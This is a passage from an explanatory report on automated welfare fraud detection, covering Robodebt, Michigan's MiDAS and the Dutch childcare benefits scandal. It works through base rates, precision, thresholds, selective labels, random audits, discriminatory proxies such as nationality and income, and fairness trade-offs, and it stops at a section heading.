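Contempt for poor people is another possible motive. The Dutch House of Representatives found no sign of a similar approach with similar consequences for other kinds of fraud. Gijs Herderscheê, a former newspaper journalist, testified that social security had come to seem synonymous with fraud. Contempt and fear lead to much the same behaviour, but evidence that fraud is rare should reassure only officials who are motivated by fear. Kamp's disbelief of the compliance figures does not show which motive he had,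 because he had grounds for thinking them too optimistic. He also said he wanted to preserve social security by reserving it for people who needed it, and parties of the left supported tough measures too. Contempt certainly does not describe Veld, who angered the social affairs ministry by delaying the recoveries.

Officials may have been too eager to please ministers. Carney cites Paul Henman's 2025 article *Robodebt Cultures and Useful Idiots* for the view that the public service had an "overly responsive" culture. Henman says in his subtitle that Robodebt was not a "techno-failure", and the order of events supports him. The department dropped its checks with employers before it automated the work. Officials set aside doubts about the scheme's legality before Cabinet adopted it, and the software then carried out their decisions.

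Dutch officials described similar habits. In 2016, Gerard Blankestijn, the director of the benefits office, stopped passing on warnings about the effect on parents after parliament rejected a motion to let one group repay only their missing contributions. He concluded that this was what politicians wanted, and considered himself a loyal civil servant. The office had also followed parliament's wishes in its early years, when it put speed ahead of checks, which left the system open to fraud. Obedience explains only how political demands reached the staff, so fear or a need for savings is still necessary to explain why politicians later asked for toughness.

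Robodebt's illegality explains the harm it did, whatever officials' motives were. If they had followed the Social Security Act, they would have had to find out what people earned each fortnight, and the scheme would have been slower and more expensive but produced far fewer false debts. The illegality does not explain why officials wanted the debts enough to disregard the law. This explanation also fits the Netherlands less well, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019 and parliament approved the Fraud Act. An agency that fully complied with that act would still have fined people for honest mistakes.

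## How many innocent people does a fraud detector accuse?

Every method of detecting fraud sometimes flags honest people, even if it is lawful and officials apply it in good faith. The number depends largely on how common fraud is and on how suspicious officials decide a case must look before the agency acts.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Take a benefit with 100,000 recipients, of whom 1 per cent are committing fraud. This share is the base rate. A detector catches 90 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest people:

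Fraudsters flagged: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

Honest people flagged: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950

Precision: 900 ÷ (900 + 4,950) ≈ 15%

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is about 15 per cent here, so about 85 of every 100 people flagged are innocent. This happens even though the detector is working properly and clears 95 per cent of honest people. Honest people outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5 per cent of them produces more flags than catching most of the fraudsters.

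The same detector gives very different results if fraud is rarer or more common.

| Base rate | Fraudsters caught | Fraudsters missed | Honest people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

The number of honest people flagged hardly changes from row to row, so an official who overestimates fraud will also overestimate the share of flags that are right. Henk Kamp suspected that at least 10 per cent of claimants had undeclared work. If 10 per cent did, two thirds of this detector's flags would be right, but at his ministry's figure of 2.9 per cent for social assistance, only about a third would be.

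An agency can also move the threshold, the risk score above which it flags a case. In the next table, the base rate is still 1 per cent. The scores of honest people and fraudsters are assumed to form two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that at one threshold the agency flags 90 per cent of fraudsters and 5 per cent of honest people, as above.

| Threshold | Honest people flagged | Fraudsters caught | Fraudsters missed | Precision |
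|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 19,800 | 980 | 20 | 5% |
| As in the example | 4,950 | 900 | 100 | 15% |
| High | 990 | 730 | 270 | 42% |
| Very high | 99 | 430 | 570 | 81% |

Raising the threshold from very low to the one in the example spares 14,850 honest people but misses 80 more fraudsters, or about 186 people spared for each extra fraudster missed. Raising it again to the high threshold spares 23 honest people for each extra fraudster missed, and going from high to very high spares only three. The best threshold depends on how bad it is to accuse an honest person compared with missing a fraudster.

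### Putting a price on each mistake

Let p be the probability that a particular person is committing fraud. Acting against someone honest is a false positive and costs C_FP. Leaving a fraudster alone is a false negative and costs C_FN. Acting is the better choice when the expected cost of leaving the case alone is greater than the expected cost of acting:

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

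p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a missed fraud costs €1,000. If a false positive costs only €50 in agency paperwork, the threshold is 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 5 per cent. If harm to the innocent person brings the total cost of a false positive to €5,000, the threshold is 5,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 83 per cent.

With the bell curves above, a threshold of 5 per cent flags about 820 fraudsters and 2,200 honest people. Raising the threshold to 83 per cent reduces this to about 260 fraudsters and fewer than 20 honest people. If the agency chose the 5 per cent threshold because it counted only the cost of its paperwork, but each false accusation did €5,000 of harm, it would cause €11 million of harm to prevent €820,000 of fraud.

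*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2017) derives a similar rule for judges deciding whether to detain defendants before trial, and notes that the principles apply in other fields. It assigns every detention, including justified ones, a burden *c*, measured in crimes prevented. Under its rule, a judge should detain a defendant whose probability of committing a violent crime exceeds *c*. Paperwork is similar, since a check takes staff time whoever receives it. Counting paperwork for every check changes the lower threshold only slightly, to exactly 5 per cent.

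Their basic model also assumes that detention costs the same for every defendant, though they say this can be relaxed. The assumption would be a poor one for benefits, because when an award is larger, the state can lose more to fraud and an innocent family loses more if the payment stops. The Dutch procedure called "high benefit, high risk" took account of the state's possible loss but not the family's.

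*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* explains how to avoid choosing combinations of costs that make no economic sense. In an agency's own accounts, a false positive is profitable if the agency collects a debt that the person doesn't owe and never has to return the money. C_FP is then negative, and following the formula means accusing everybody. The penalties in Michigan and the recovery target in the Netherlands gave officials an incentive to accuse more people.

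### Why a check needs less certainty than an accusation

A polite request for a payslip takes an honest person only a little time to answer, so an agency can reasonably send one to people who are probably innocent. An accusation can leave them without income, so the agency needs to be much surer before making one. It can use a low threshold to decide whom to ask, then accuse someone only if the answers provide strong evidence.

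In the first example, a flagged person has a 15 per cent chance of being a fraudster. Suppose the agency then asks employers for pay records, which point to fraud for 95 per cent of the flagged fraudsters and 1 per cent of the flagged honest people. About 855 fraudsters and 50 honest people remain under suspicion, so the probability that any one of them is a fraudster rises to about 95 per cent, above the higher threshold.

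Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose every fraudster ignores the agency's letter, but so do 30 per cent of the honest people, because they have moved, are ill or do not understand it. The people who do not reply are then 900 fraudsters and 1,485 honest people, so the probability of fraud is only 38 per cent. That probability would justify a telephone call, but not a finding of fraud like those MiDAS issued when people did not reply.

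This calculation leaves out deterrence, since catching one person may discourage others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that their rule covers only immediate effects. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) includes deterrence in a mathematical model in which an organisation audits applicants who might cheat. In the model, more auditing helps at first because it deters cheats. Once they are deterred, further auditing only produces more false flags, and eventually qualified people stop applying. Total welfare therefore rises and then falls as auditing increases. In the paper's simulation, the organisation preferred more auditing than was best overall.

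A 10 per cent chance of a €1,000 penalty and a 2 per cent chance of a €5,000 penalty have the same expected value, but the second is cheaper for an agency because it needs less detection. The model assumes that harm to the wrongly accused grows faster than the penalty, so a €5,000 penalty does more than five times the harm of a €1,000 one. An agency that funds detection but does not bear that harm therefore has a reason to prefer harsh penalties. Michigan's fourfold penalty fits this pattern, but the model cannot establish why the state chose it.

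### How often was the Dutch model right?

Of the three systems, only the Dutch risk classification model has a full table of what officials did with the cases it selected. The benefits office published the table in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which covers 2014 to 2019.

| What officials did with the benefit | Rent benefit | Childcare benefit | Both | Share |
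|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped it | 26,069 | 10,181 | 36,250 | 39% |
| Lowered it | 19,186 | 6,155 | 25,341 | 27% |
| Left it unchanged | 17,380 | 7,866 | 25,246 | 27% |
| Raised it | 4,115 | 1,813 | 5,928 | 6% |
| All applications selected | 66,828 | 26,054 | 92,882 | |

(The outcomes add up to 117 fewer than the total.)

These applications came from 80,009 people, and 26,812 of them sent no evidence when the office asked for it. The model's precision depends on what counts as a correct selection.

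| What counts as correct | Applications | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Any correction to the benefit, up or down | 67,519 | 73% |
| A label of "intent or gross negligence" | 3,697 | 4% |
| A fine | 170 | 0.2% |

Counting people instead of applications makes little difference. The office labelled 2,546 of the 80,009 people, or 3 per cent, and fined 120, or 0.15 per cent.

The 73 per cent includes applicants whose benefit went up because they had been due to receive too little. Leaving them out lowers the figure to 66 per cent. Many of the corrections were also small. In 17,015 of the rent benefit cases, officials took away €500 or less. If only larger reductions counted, precision for rent benefit would drop from 68 to 42 per cent.

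The 39 per cent of benefits that officials stopped are harder to interpret, because officials could stop a childcare benefit just because information was missing (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the December 2024 follow-up, examined 100 childcare benefits that officials had stopped after the model selected them. Officials had asked for documents in 92 of these cases. In 88 they received an incomplete reply or none, and they sent a reminder in six of those 88. Across both benefits, officials stopped 24,828 payments after they had asked for evidence but sent no reminder.

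If we treat the stopped benefits as unknown and assume that officials were right whenever they lowered a benefit, between 27 and 66 per cent of selected applicants were due to receive too much. Officials were applying overly strict rules at the time, so even 27 per cent may be too high.

The label is a poor measure of dishonesty because officials sometimes gave it for the size of the debt alone, so the 4 per cent partly reflects how much people owed. Officials gave the label in 12 per cent of the childcare cases and 0.9 per cent of the rent cases. The average childcare benefit under review was nearly five times the average rent benefit, which is a simpler explanation for the gap than parents cheating more often than tenants, though that is possible too.

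Fines are rarer still, at one in 500 selected applications, but fraud may have been more common, because the office could stop a benefit and reclaim the money without fining anyone. None of the three figures measures fraud. The first is the most relevant to the model's official purpose of finding applications with errors. By that measure, the model may have helped officials decide whom to check, but it gave them no good grounds for thinking that the people it selected were dishonest.

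### Why an agency cannot learn its error rate from its own suspects

In the first example, the agency checks 5,850 flagged people and finds 900 fraudsters. Those results alone would suggest that 15 per cent of recipients cheat, when the true figure is 1 per cent. The agency has no record of the 100 fraudsters among the 94,150 people it never checked. Its files would look the same if it had missed 10,000, so it can't tell what share of fraud it catches.

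Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the true answer, or label, is available only for cases that somebody chose to examine. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which auditors check every case that scores above 0.5 and almost none of the others. In one set of cases, outcomes rise in line with the scores, and the true average is 0.5 but the audited cases average about 0.75. In a second set, the low-scoring cases have the highest outcomes, and the true average can be 0.625 while the audited cases average about 0.25. Anyone comparing only the audited cases would rank the first set above the second, although its true average is lower.

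Statistical methods can sometimes correct for the fact that only some cases were checked. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), they can give a single reliable estimate if the recorded information accounts for who was checked and every kind of case had some chance of being checked. If officials also relied on things they saw but did not record, the data may give only a range. A system that selects only the highest-scoring cases fails the second condition because low-scoring cases have no chance of being checked.

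An agency's files may be wrong even about the people it checks. The Dutch office set final awards more than a year after its reviews on average. Of the 92,882 selected applications, 64,893 came from people who received a final award above zero for that benefit and year, and 27,989 did not. Officials had stopped 36,250 benefits, so in at least 8,261 of those cases the person still received a final award above zero. A stopped payment therefore did not always mean that the person was entitled to nothing. But 8,261 is not a count of mistakes, because some of these awards may have covered only the months before the benefit stopped.

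Appeals correct some wrong decisions, but few people appeal. Applicants lodged objections in 3,736 of the Dutch cases, or 4 per cent, and took 334 to court. In the follow-up's sample of 100 stopped childcare benefits, 30 people challenged the decision, counting requests for a revision, and 21 succeeded. As with Michigan's appeals, this 70 per cent success rate is not the error rate for all the decisions. The 70 people who made no challenge were not necessarily guilty, since some had probably lost their papers or given up. Michigan's 93 per cent is more informative because officials reviewed old findings themselves.

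### What random audits cost

The remedy is to check some people at random. If every recipient has a known chance of selection, the agency can scale the results up to the whole population, including people no model would have flagged. It then learns the base rate and how much fraud its detector misses.

Random audits are an inefficient way to find fraud. In the example, 1,000 random checks would find about ten fraudsters and trouble 990 honest people, while 1,000 checks on flagged people would find about 150 fraudsters. The random checks would also give only a rough estimate of the base rate, with a margin of error spanning about 0.4 to 1.6 per cent. Halving that range would take 4,000 checks. Missed fraud is even harder to measure, since 1,000 random checks of people the detector had cleared would find about one fraudster.

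The US tax agency, the IRS, uses random audits to estimate how many taxpayers break the rules and targeted audits to collect money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) notes that critics object to the random audits because they burden people who comply and don't target areas of known non-compliance. The paper explores ways to choose audits that serve both purposes. One simple compromise is to check the people with the highest risk scores and a small random share of everyone else.

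The harm from a random audit depends on how the agency conducts it. If the agency stops payments when someone misses a letter, it will hurt honest people at random. It will also record them as fraudsters and therefore overestimate the base rate of fraud.

### How much fraud does a random sample find?

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has estimated fraud and error from samples since 1995. For its 2025–26 figures, it reviewed 13,043 randomly chosen claims, about 0.05 per cent of the claims in payment for the benefits it measured. Staff compare official records, interview the claimant, usually by telephone, and ask for evidence such as bank statements. If they suspect fraud, a trained investigator tries to determine whether it occurred.

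DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2 per cent of its benefit spending. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) breaks this down into £6.8 billion of fraud, £2.0 billion of claimants' errors and £1.1 billion of officials' errors. Fraud therefore accounts for more than twice as much overpayment as error, and a government could not responsibly ignore it. Claimants also missed out on £1.2 billion through officials' errors and another £3.7 billion through their own.

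The averages hide large differences between benefits. In this table, the fraud and error columns are shares of spending.

| Benefit | Fraud | Claimant error | Official error | Claims overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 21 in 100 |
| Pension Credit | 3.5% | 4.6% | 2.0% | 33 in 100 |
| Housing Benefit | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 15 in 100 |
| Personal Independence Payment | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3 in 100 |
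| State Pension | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2 in 100 |

Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes or out of work. Pension Credit tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners, and more than half of its overpaid claims were wrong by less than £10 a week.

DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that these estimates are "not a measure of proven fraud", because suspicion of intent is enough to count a case as fraud. If a claimant does not cooperate with a review, staff stop the benefit and at first record the case as fraud. If the person claims again within four months in the same circumstances and at a similar rate, statisticians remove the fraud from the estimate. If the person does not return and nothing else looked suspicious, statisticians usually treat the case as inconclusive and leave it out. Under a separate rule, the department now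 removes assumed fraud for people who take part without sending all the evidence, if they later supply it and claim Universal Credit again. This change lowered its estimate for 2024–25 by £130 million.

Another rule makes fraud look slightly larger relative to error. If the problems found in a claim add up to more than the actual overpayment, the statisticians count fraud first, then the claimant's errors and finally the officials' errors. DWP acknowledges that this may understate both kinds of error. The National Audit Office also disputes how the department classifies some errors. When claimants fail to declare income from another DWP benefit, the department sometimes records a claimant error, although it already has a record of those payments. The auditors would call that an official error. Overpayments of this kind came to an estimated £62 million.

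Despite these faults, a random sample lets outsiders judge whether enforcement is working without relying on how much money an agency says it has recovered. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Welfare trends report* (2026), overpayments of Universal Credit rose from 9.4 per cent of spending in 2019–20 to 14.7 per cent in 2021–22, after the department relaxed its checks during the pandemic, then fell to 8.5 per cent in 2025–26. The department increased its staff working on fraud and error from 4,700 to 15,000 between 2020–21 and 2025–26. The Office for Budget Responsibility thinks the fall was very likely due mostly to the return of normal checks and this extra work. It also warns that the samples are small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the latest Universal Credit figure is about two percentage points wide, and for self-employed claimants it is about five.

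The share of claims overpaid is closer to the base rate an overpayment detector needs than the share of spending is, because a few large frauds can cost as much as many small ones. If a detector caught 90 per cent of overpaid claims and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, about 83 per cent of its flags would be correct for Universal Credit, but only 27 per cent for State Pension.

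## How did nationality and low income become signs of risk?

An overall error rate does not show which people are wrongly flagged. The Dutch risk classification model selected childcare benefit applicants without Dutch nationality about six times as often as Dutch applicants. Half of the parents it selected had reported an income of €12,000 a year or less.

A person's background can affect a risk score in three ways, all of which occurred in the Dutch model. A model may directly use a protected trait, such as nationality, which the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. It may use a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that is correlated with the trait. Or it may use a feature that is correlated with poverty, because poor people receive larger benefits and their circumstances change more often.

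### Whom did the Dutch model select?

The benefits office's April 2022 analysis compared the people the model selected with all recipients of the same benefit. These are its figures for childcare benefit from 2014 to 2019.

| | All recipients | Selected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality | 4% | 21% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 28 years | 2 years |
| Average stated income | €38,485 | €14,948 |
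| Has a partner | 86% | 23% |
| Receives social assistance | 2% | 19% |
| Average outstanding debt | €599 | €5,588 |
| Registered for unpaid health insurance premiums | 1% | 23% |

The pattern for rent benefit was similar. People without Dutch nationality made up 7 per cent of recipients but 31 per cent of those selected. The average income was €16,030 among all recipients and €8,994 among those selected.

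These shares are enough to compare the chances of selection. For childcare benefit, the ratio between applicants without Dutch nationality and Dutch applicants is:

(21 ÷ 4) ÷ (79 ÷ 96) ≈ 6.4

For rent benefit, the figure is about 6.0. Both figures are approximate because the office rounded the percentages. They also measure the whole gap between the groups, not the effect of using nationality, because the model would have selected some of these applicants anyway for their debts or changing incomes.

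### Nationality as an input

The indicator "Dutch nationality yes/no" recorded only whether an applicant was Dutch, so someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch. It therefore cannot explain the suspicion of parents with dual nationality that many accounts of the scandal report. The office also chose whom to check in other ways. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that several of these selected parents of non-Dutch origin considerably more often, according to *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission set up partly because of the scandal.

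The childcare model used nationality in five of the six years from 2014 to 2019, according to the office's list *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*. By 2022 the office no longer knew why the designers had chosen it, but suggested that they might have used it to indicate how well someone understood the office's letters and systems, or in response to the "Bulgarian fraud", a scheme involving false addresses. Clearer letters would have dealt with honest misunderstandings better than suspicion, and one particular scheme was a poor reason to raise the score of every applicant who was not Dutch.

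In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using nationality for this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021. In April 2022 the state secretary for finance accepted that the discrimination should never have happened, but said that lacking Dutch nationality could never by itself have led the model to select an application.

Even if nationality alone could never lead to selection, the model could still have discriminated. Imagine a simple model that selects everyone with more than 75 points. Two applicants each have 70 points because their incomes, debts and addresses are alike. One of them is not Dutch, which adds 10 points, so the model selects only that person. The real model combined its indicators in a more complicated way, but an indicator can decide a close case in any such system.

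The Staatssecretaris van Financiën also reported that people the model selected would probably still have been in the highest risk group if one characteristic had been different. The office inferred this from large average differences between the two groups on many indicators. If the inference is right, nationality changed the result only for people near the cut-off, but the averages don't show how many people that was. A direct test would score the same applications twice, changing only the nationality, and count how many the model no longer selected.

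The law does not require nationality to be the only cause either. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme describes a two-step test. The first step is whether the government distinguished between people by race or nationality, directly or indirectly. The second is whether it had an objective justification, meaning a legitimate aim and a suitable, necessary and proportionate way of achieving it. Direct distinctions by race are always unlawful. Distinctions by nationality are allowed where nationality itself matters legally, as in the rules on travel without border checks. In other cases, they overlap in practice with distinctions by ethnic origin and need a very strong justification.

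### The service number as a proxy

The childcare model also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number in two of the six years. The Netherlands introduced these numbers in 1989, and immigrants receive theirs after they arrive. The office's own data protection assessment described the indicator's purpose as determining "how long someone has been in the Netherlands". The designers therefore intended the indicator to reflect migration.

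The government had not drawn attention to this indicator in its earlier letters to parliament. It informed the data protection authority on 20 April 2022, a day before it told parliament that the indicator could be linked to nationality.

The number also picked out different people than the nationality indicator did. Half of the selected parents had a number no more than two years old, but only 21 per cent lacked Dutch nationality. Some of those with recent numbers may have been Dutch citizens who had recently moved from the Caribbean parts of the kingdom or from abroad. The comparison is uncertain because the office used the two indicators in different numbers of monthly runs, and the figures may not cover exactly the same people.

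### Why did low income look risky?

Suppose two families, one poor and one rich, each overstate their yearly childcare costs by €1,000. The state overpays the poor family, reimbursed at 96 per cent, by €960 and the rich family, reimbursed at 33.3 per cent, by €333. An agency that wants to recover the most money per check will therefore concentrate on the poor, even if rich and poor make mistakes equally often. The office's "high benefit, high risk" procedure did this openly. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme points out that the procedure was bound to affect mainly people on the lowest incomes.

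The risk classification model estimated the chance of an error, not its size, so it matters more here that people with unstable lives have more changes to report and more chances to get one wrong. The selected parents had moved house 1.9 times on average, compared with 0.8 times among all recipients, and their incomes had risen by 45 per cent in a year, compared with 11 per cent. Single parents may also have more complicated arrangements to report, such as shared custody. Since most single parents are mothers, an indicator for having a partner can also act as a proxy for sex.

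Other indicators had less to do with how a benefit is calculated. One was unpaid health insurance premiums, which the model used in all six years. The office acknowledged in 2022 that unpaid premiums were a sign of money trouble and did not directly suggest a wrong application. It guessed that the designers had thought people with unpaid premiums might be more tempted to "borrow" from the benefits office by making a false claim. That reasoning treats poverty itself as a motive for fraud.

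The model also used outstanding debts as an indicator in every year, which let earlier decisions affect later ones. The office reasoned that a debt could mean it had already corrected someone's benefit. But under the all-or-nothing rule, the family that was €100 short would have had a debt of €9,984. When the family next applied, the model could have raised its risk score because of that debt. So the office's harshness could raise a family's score directly, as well as through the past decisions that staff used to train the model.

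Dutch equal treatment law lists race, sex and nationality among its protected grounds, but not income. A model that selects poor people is therefore easier to defend than one that selects foreigners, although many applicants are both poor and foreign.

### How did past investigations shape Rotterdam's model?

Journalists have examined a similar system in Rotterdam more closely than anyone outside the tax authority has examined the national model. From 2017 the city used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to score around 30,000 residents who received social assistance, and investigated people with high scores. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data, and published a reconstruction with the magazine WIRED in 2023.

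The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' judgements of people. It was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. When the journalists compared risk scores across groups and changed individual characteristics, they found that the model tended to give higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch.

The training data could produce such differences even if these groups broke the rules no more often than others. Suppose 10 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women have an error in their claims. A city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 100 errors. It investigates 1,000 women after receiving tips about them and finds 300. A model trained on these 2,000 files would rate women as three times as risky as men because the city chose whom to investigate differently for each group.

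Checking one group more often does not always mislead a model. If the city had chosen people at random and investigated twice as many women as men, it would have found twice as many errors among women, but the error rate would have been 10 per cent in both groups. A model trained on the results of all those investigations, including the cases with no errors, could still estimate each group's risk correctly. A model that also counted everyone the city had not investigated as honest would rate women as riskier because the city had checked more of them.

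The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme warns that this can become a feedback loop, in which each round of checks seems to justify the next. Rotterdam had not selected residents at random for its earlier investigations, so nobody could tell from the results how much of the difference in scores reflected real errors. The city stopped using the model in 2021, after its audit office warned of biased results.

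### Denmark, Sweden and France

Denmark's benefits authority has faced similar accusations. Amnesty International reported in November 2024 that the authority used up to 60 models to look for fraud, one of which used a person's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area as an input. The authority rejected Amnesty's view that this was probably a form of social scoring, which European law bans.

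In the same month, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of about 6,000 Swedish parents whose claims for sick-child benefit the social insurance agency had checked. The agency's model had disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes. The agency said its system was lawful.

The French family benefits fund calculates scores using data on more than 32 million people. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring, arguing that it discriminated against poor and disabled people. The fund has said that its scores are mainly meant to find errors. The Dutch office made the same defence. It has some merit, because people who have made an error may benefit from an early correction, depending on what the agency does after finding the error.

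### May an agency use a feature that predicts error?

Supporters of risk scores argue that an agency that ignores useful information will check more honest people for every error it finds. If recent immigrants do make more mistakes because they find the forms difficult, a model that leaves out recent immigration will be less accurate, and some of the people it misses may build up larger debts.

A correlation is still a weak reason to treat an individual with suspicion. Most people who immigrated recently may have filled in the form correctly, and they cannot change when they arrived as they could correct a wrong address or a rounded rent. An agency that knows why a group makes mistakes can also deal with the cause, for instance by translating its letters.

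A Dutch working group drafting standards for government profiling disagreed over whether indirect distinctions by race can be justified, according to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme. The majority thought an objective justification could exist in theory. Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom and Controle Alt Delete replied that none exists in practice when a government uses risk profiles, and that the standards should not leave room for one.

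Removing the protected trait may achieve little if proxies for it remain. In a hypothetical group of 9,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants, 5 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 80 per cent of the foreign applicants have a service number less than five years old. An agency that checks everyone with a new number will check 450 Dutch applicants and 800 foreign applicants. Foreign applicants are then 16 times as likely to be checked, even though the agency never looks at nationality. Dropping nationality as a criterion would help only the 200 foreign applicants with older numbers.

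An agency can remove the number too, but the model may then rely more on income, debts or house moves, which also differ between the groups. Checking for this requires comparing the results by nationality or ethnic origin. European privacy law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, so the data needed to detect discrimination is often missing. The Staatscommissie opposes profiling but supports collecting such data to measure inequality, provided that people consent and describe their own background.

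Discrimination can also occur after people have been selected for investigation. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported in October that the fraud unit of the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefit, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The finding came from an internal analysis, which the agency's board had had since December. The social affairs minister, Hans Vijlbrief, wanted a thorough investigation. The difference could come from whom the unit investigated, how its staff judged them or what those people had done. Changing a model's inputs would address only the first.

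### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with accurate data, people disagree about what it means for a system to treat two groups equally. One standard is equal precision, which means a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups. Another is an equal false positive rate, which means people with correct claims are equally likely to be flagged in both groups. A third is that the system catches the same share of errors in each group.

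Let *p* be a group's base rate, *T* the share of its errors that the system catches and *F* its false positive rate. Precision is then:

pT ÷ (pT + (1 − p)F)

If two groups have different base rates but the same *T* and *F*, their precision must differ. In this example, each group has 10,000 people, with errors in 5 per cent of group A's claims and 10 per cent of group B's. Each pair of rows shows what happens if the agency equalises two of the measures.

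| What the agency makes equal | Group | Errors caught | Honest people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and share of errors caught | A | 400 (80%) | 400 (4.2%) | 50% |
| | B | 800 (80%) | 800 (8.9%) | 50% |
| False positive rate and share of errors caught | A | 400 (80%) | 475 (5%) | 46% |
| | B | 800 (80%) | 450 (5%) | 64% |
| Precision and false positive rate | A | 380 (76%) | 380 (4%) | 50% |
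| | B | 360 (36%) | 360 (4%) | 50% |

If precision and the detection rate are the same for both groups, honest people in group B are twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A. The agency can make precision and the false positive rate equal only by catching a much smaller share of the errors in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this conflict in 2017. It disappears if the base rates are the same or the system makes no mistakes, but neither is likely.

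In a study of pretrial detention, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that applying one threshold to everybody prevents the most harm for a given cost, but usually produces different error rates between groups. Equalising those rates requires a different threshold for each group, so a welfare agency would have to treat two people with the same risk differently because of their background. Amsterdam later faced such choices when it tried to build a fair welfare model.

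An agency can't choose between these standards by mathematics alone, but it can consider what happens to the people it flags. If a flag leads only to a short phone call, it does little harm, and the agency has a reasonable case for equal precision, which avoids wasting staff time. If a flag stops a family's income, the false positive rate matters more, because it is the share of honest people in each group who are harmed. The Dutch office paid new applicants nothing while it reviewed them.

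The calculation also assumes that the base rates are known. In the Dutch and Rotterdam cases, the evidence that one group made more errors came from selective checks and, in the Dutch case, also from overly strict decisions. An agency could therefore defend unequal treatment by pointing to a difference that its own investigations had created.

### The call to stop profiling

On 7 May 2026 the Staatscommissie advised the Dutch government to stop its current and planned uses of data-driven profiling and to prevent it from spreading. The advice allows profiling to return only if the government can first show that a system is necessary, proportionate and free of discriminatory effects. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described the advice less strictly, as a temporary halt until safeguards were in place.

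The commission thought better technical standards would not be enough. Agencies have largely had to police themselves, and the commission gave several examples of agencies failing to do so. DUO, which pays student grants, apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination after its checks on students living away from home had disproportionately affected those with a migration background. The commission also cited research concluding that statistical tests alone can neither establish nor remove discrimination.

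People who deal with several agencies may also face one investigation after another if all the agencies' profiles select them. Each agency may consider its own profile proportionate, and no single agency would see the repeated investigations. The commission therefore wanted a central supervisor to assess any future profiles, including their combined effect, before agencies used them.

It recommended checking people at random or checking everyone instead. Its *Principes voor profilering* argues that agencies often claim, without having shown it, that profiling is more effective than random checks. It also warns that counting violations is too narrow a test, because people outside the profile may become less careful once they expect no checks.

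Random checks would remove the bias in selection, but they find much less fraud than a good detector does with the same staff, and the commission does not estimate how much more fraud would go undetected. It makes a stronger case that agencies should have to prove the advantage of profiling. Agencies could do this by checking a random sample alongside the cases the model selects, which would also show whether the model treats some groups worse.

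The government has not yet given a substantive answer to the recommendations. On 10 June, the MP Beckerman asked it to carry them out (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). In July, the interior minister, Heerma, said that the cabinet would respond to the advice together with the commission's final report, published on 8 June (*Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). A Senate committee discussed both reports with former commission members on 29 September (Eerste Kamer, *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme*, 2026). In mid-October, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026) still discussed the planning of the cabinet's response.

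## Why did reviews, appeals and watchdogs not stop the harm sooner?

Someone in authority knew about most of these faults years before the harm stopped. The Dutch government's lawyer suggested a milder rule in 2009. Lawyers in an Australian department doubted in 2014 that averaging was legal. A Michigan judge blamed MiDAS for a false accusation six months after the system went live.

Carney, an early public critic of Robodebt, describes "an almost total breakdown of the institutional checks and balances" in Australia. He notes that countries rely on different safeguards against bad official decisions. Some hold hearings before new rules take effect, some depend on the courts, and Australia depends mostly on tribunals that can remake a decision. Each of these safeguards has failed against an automated welfare system in at least one country.

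### Before launch: how a legal warning disappeared

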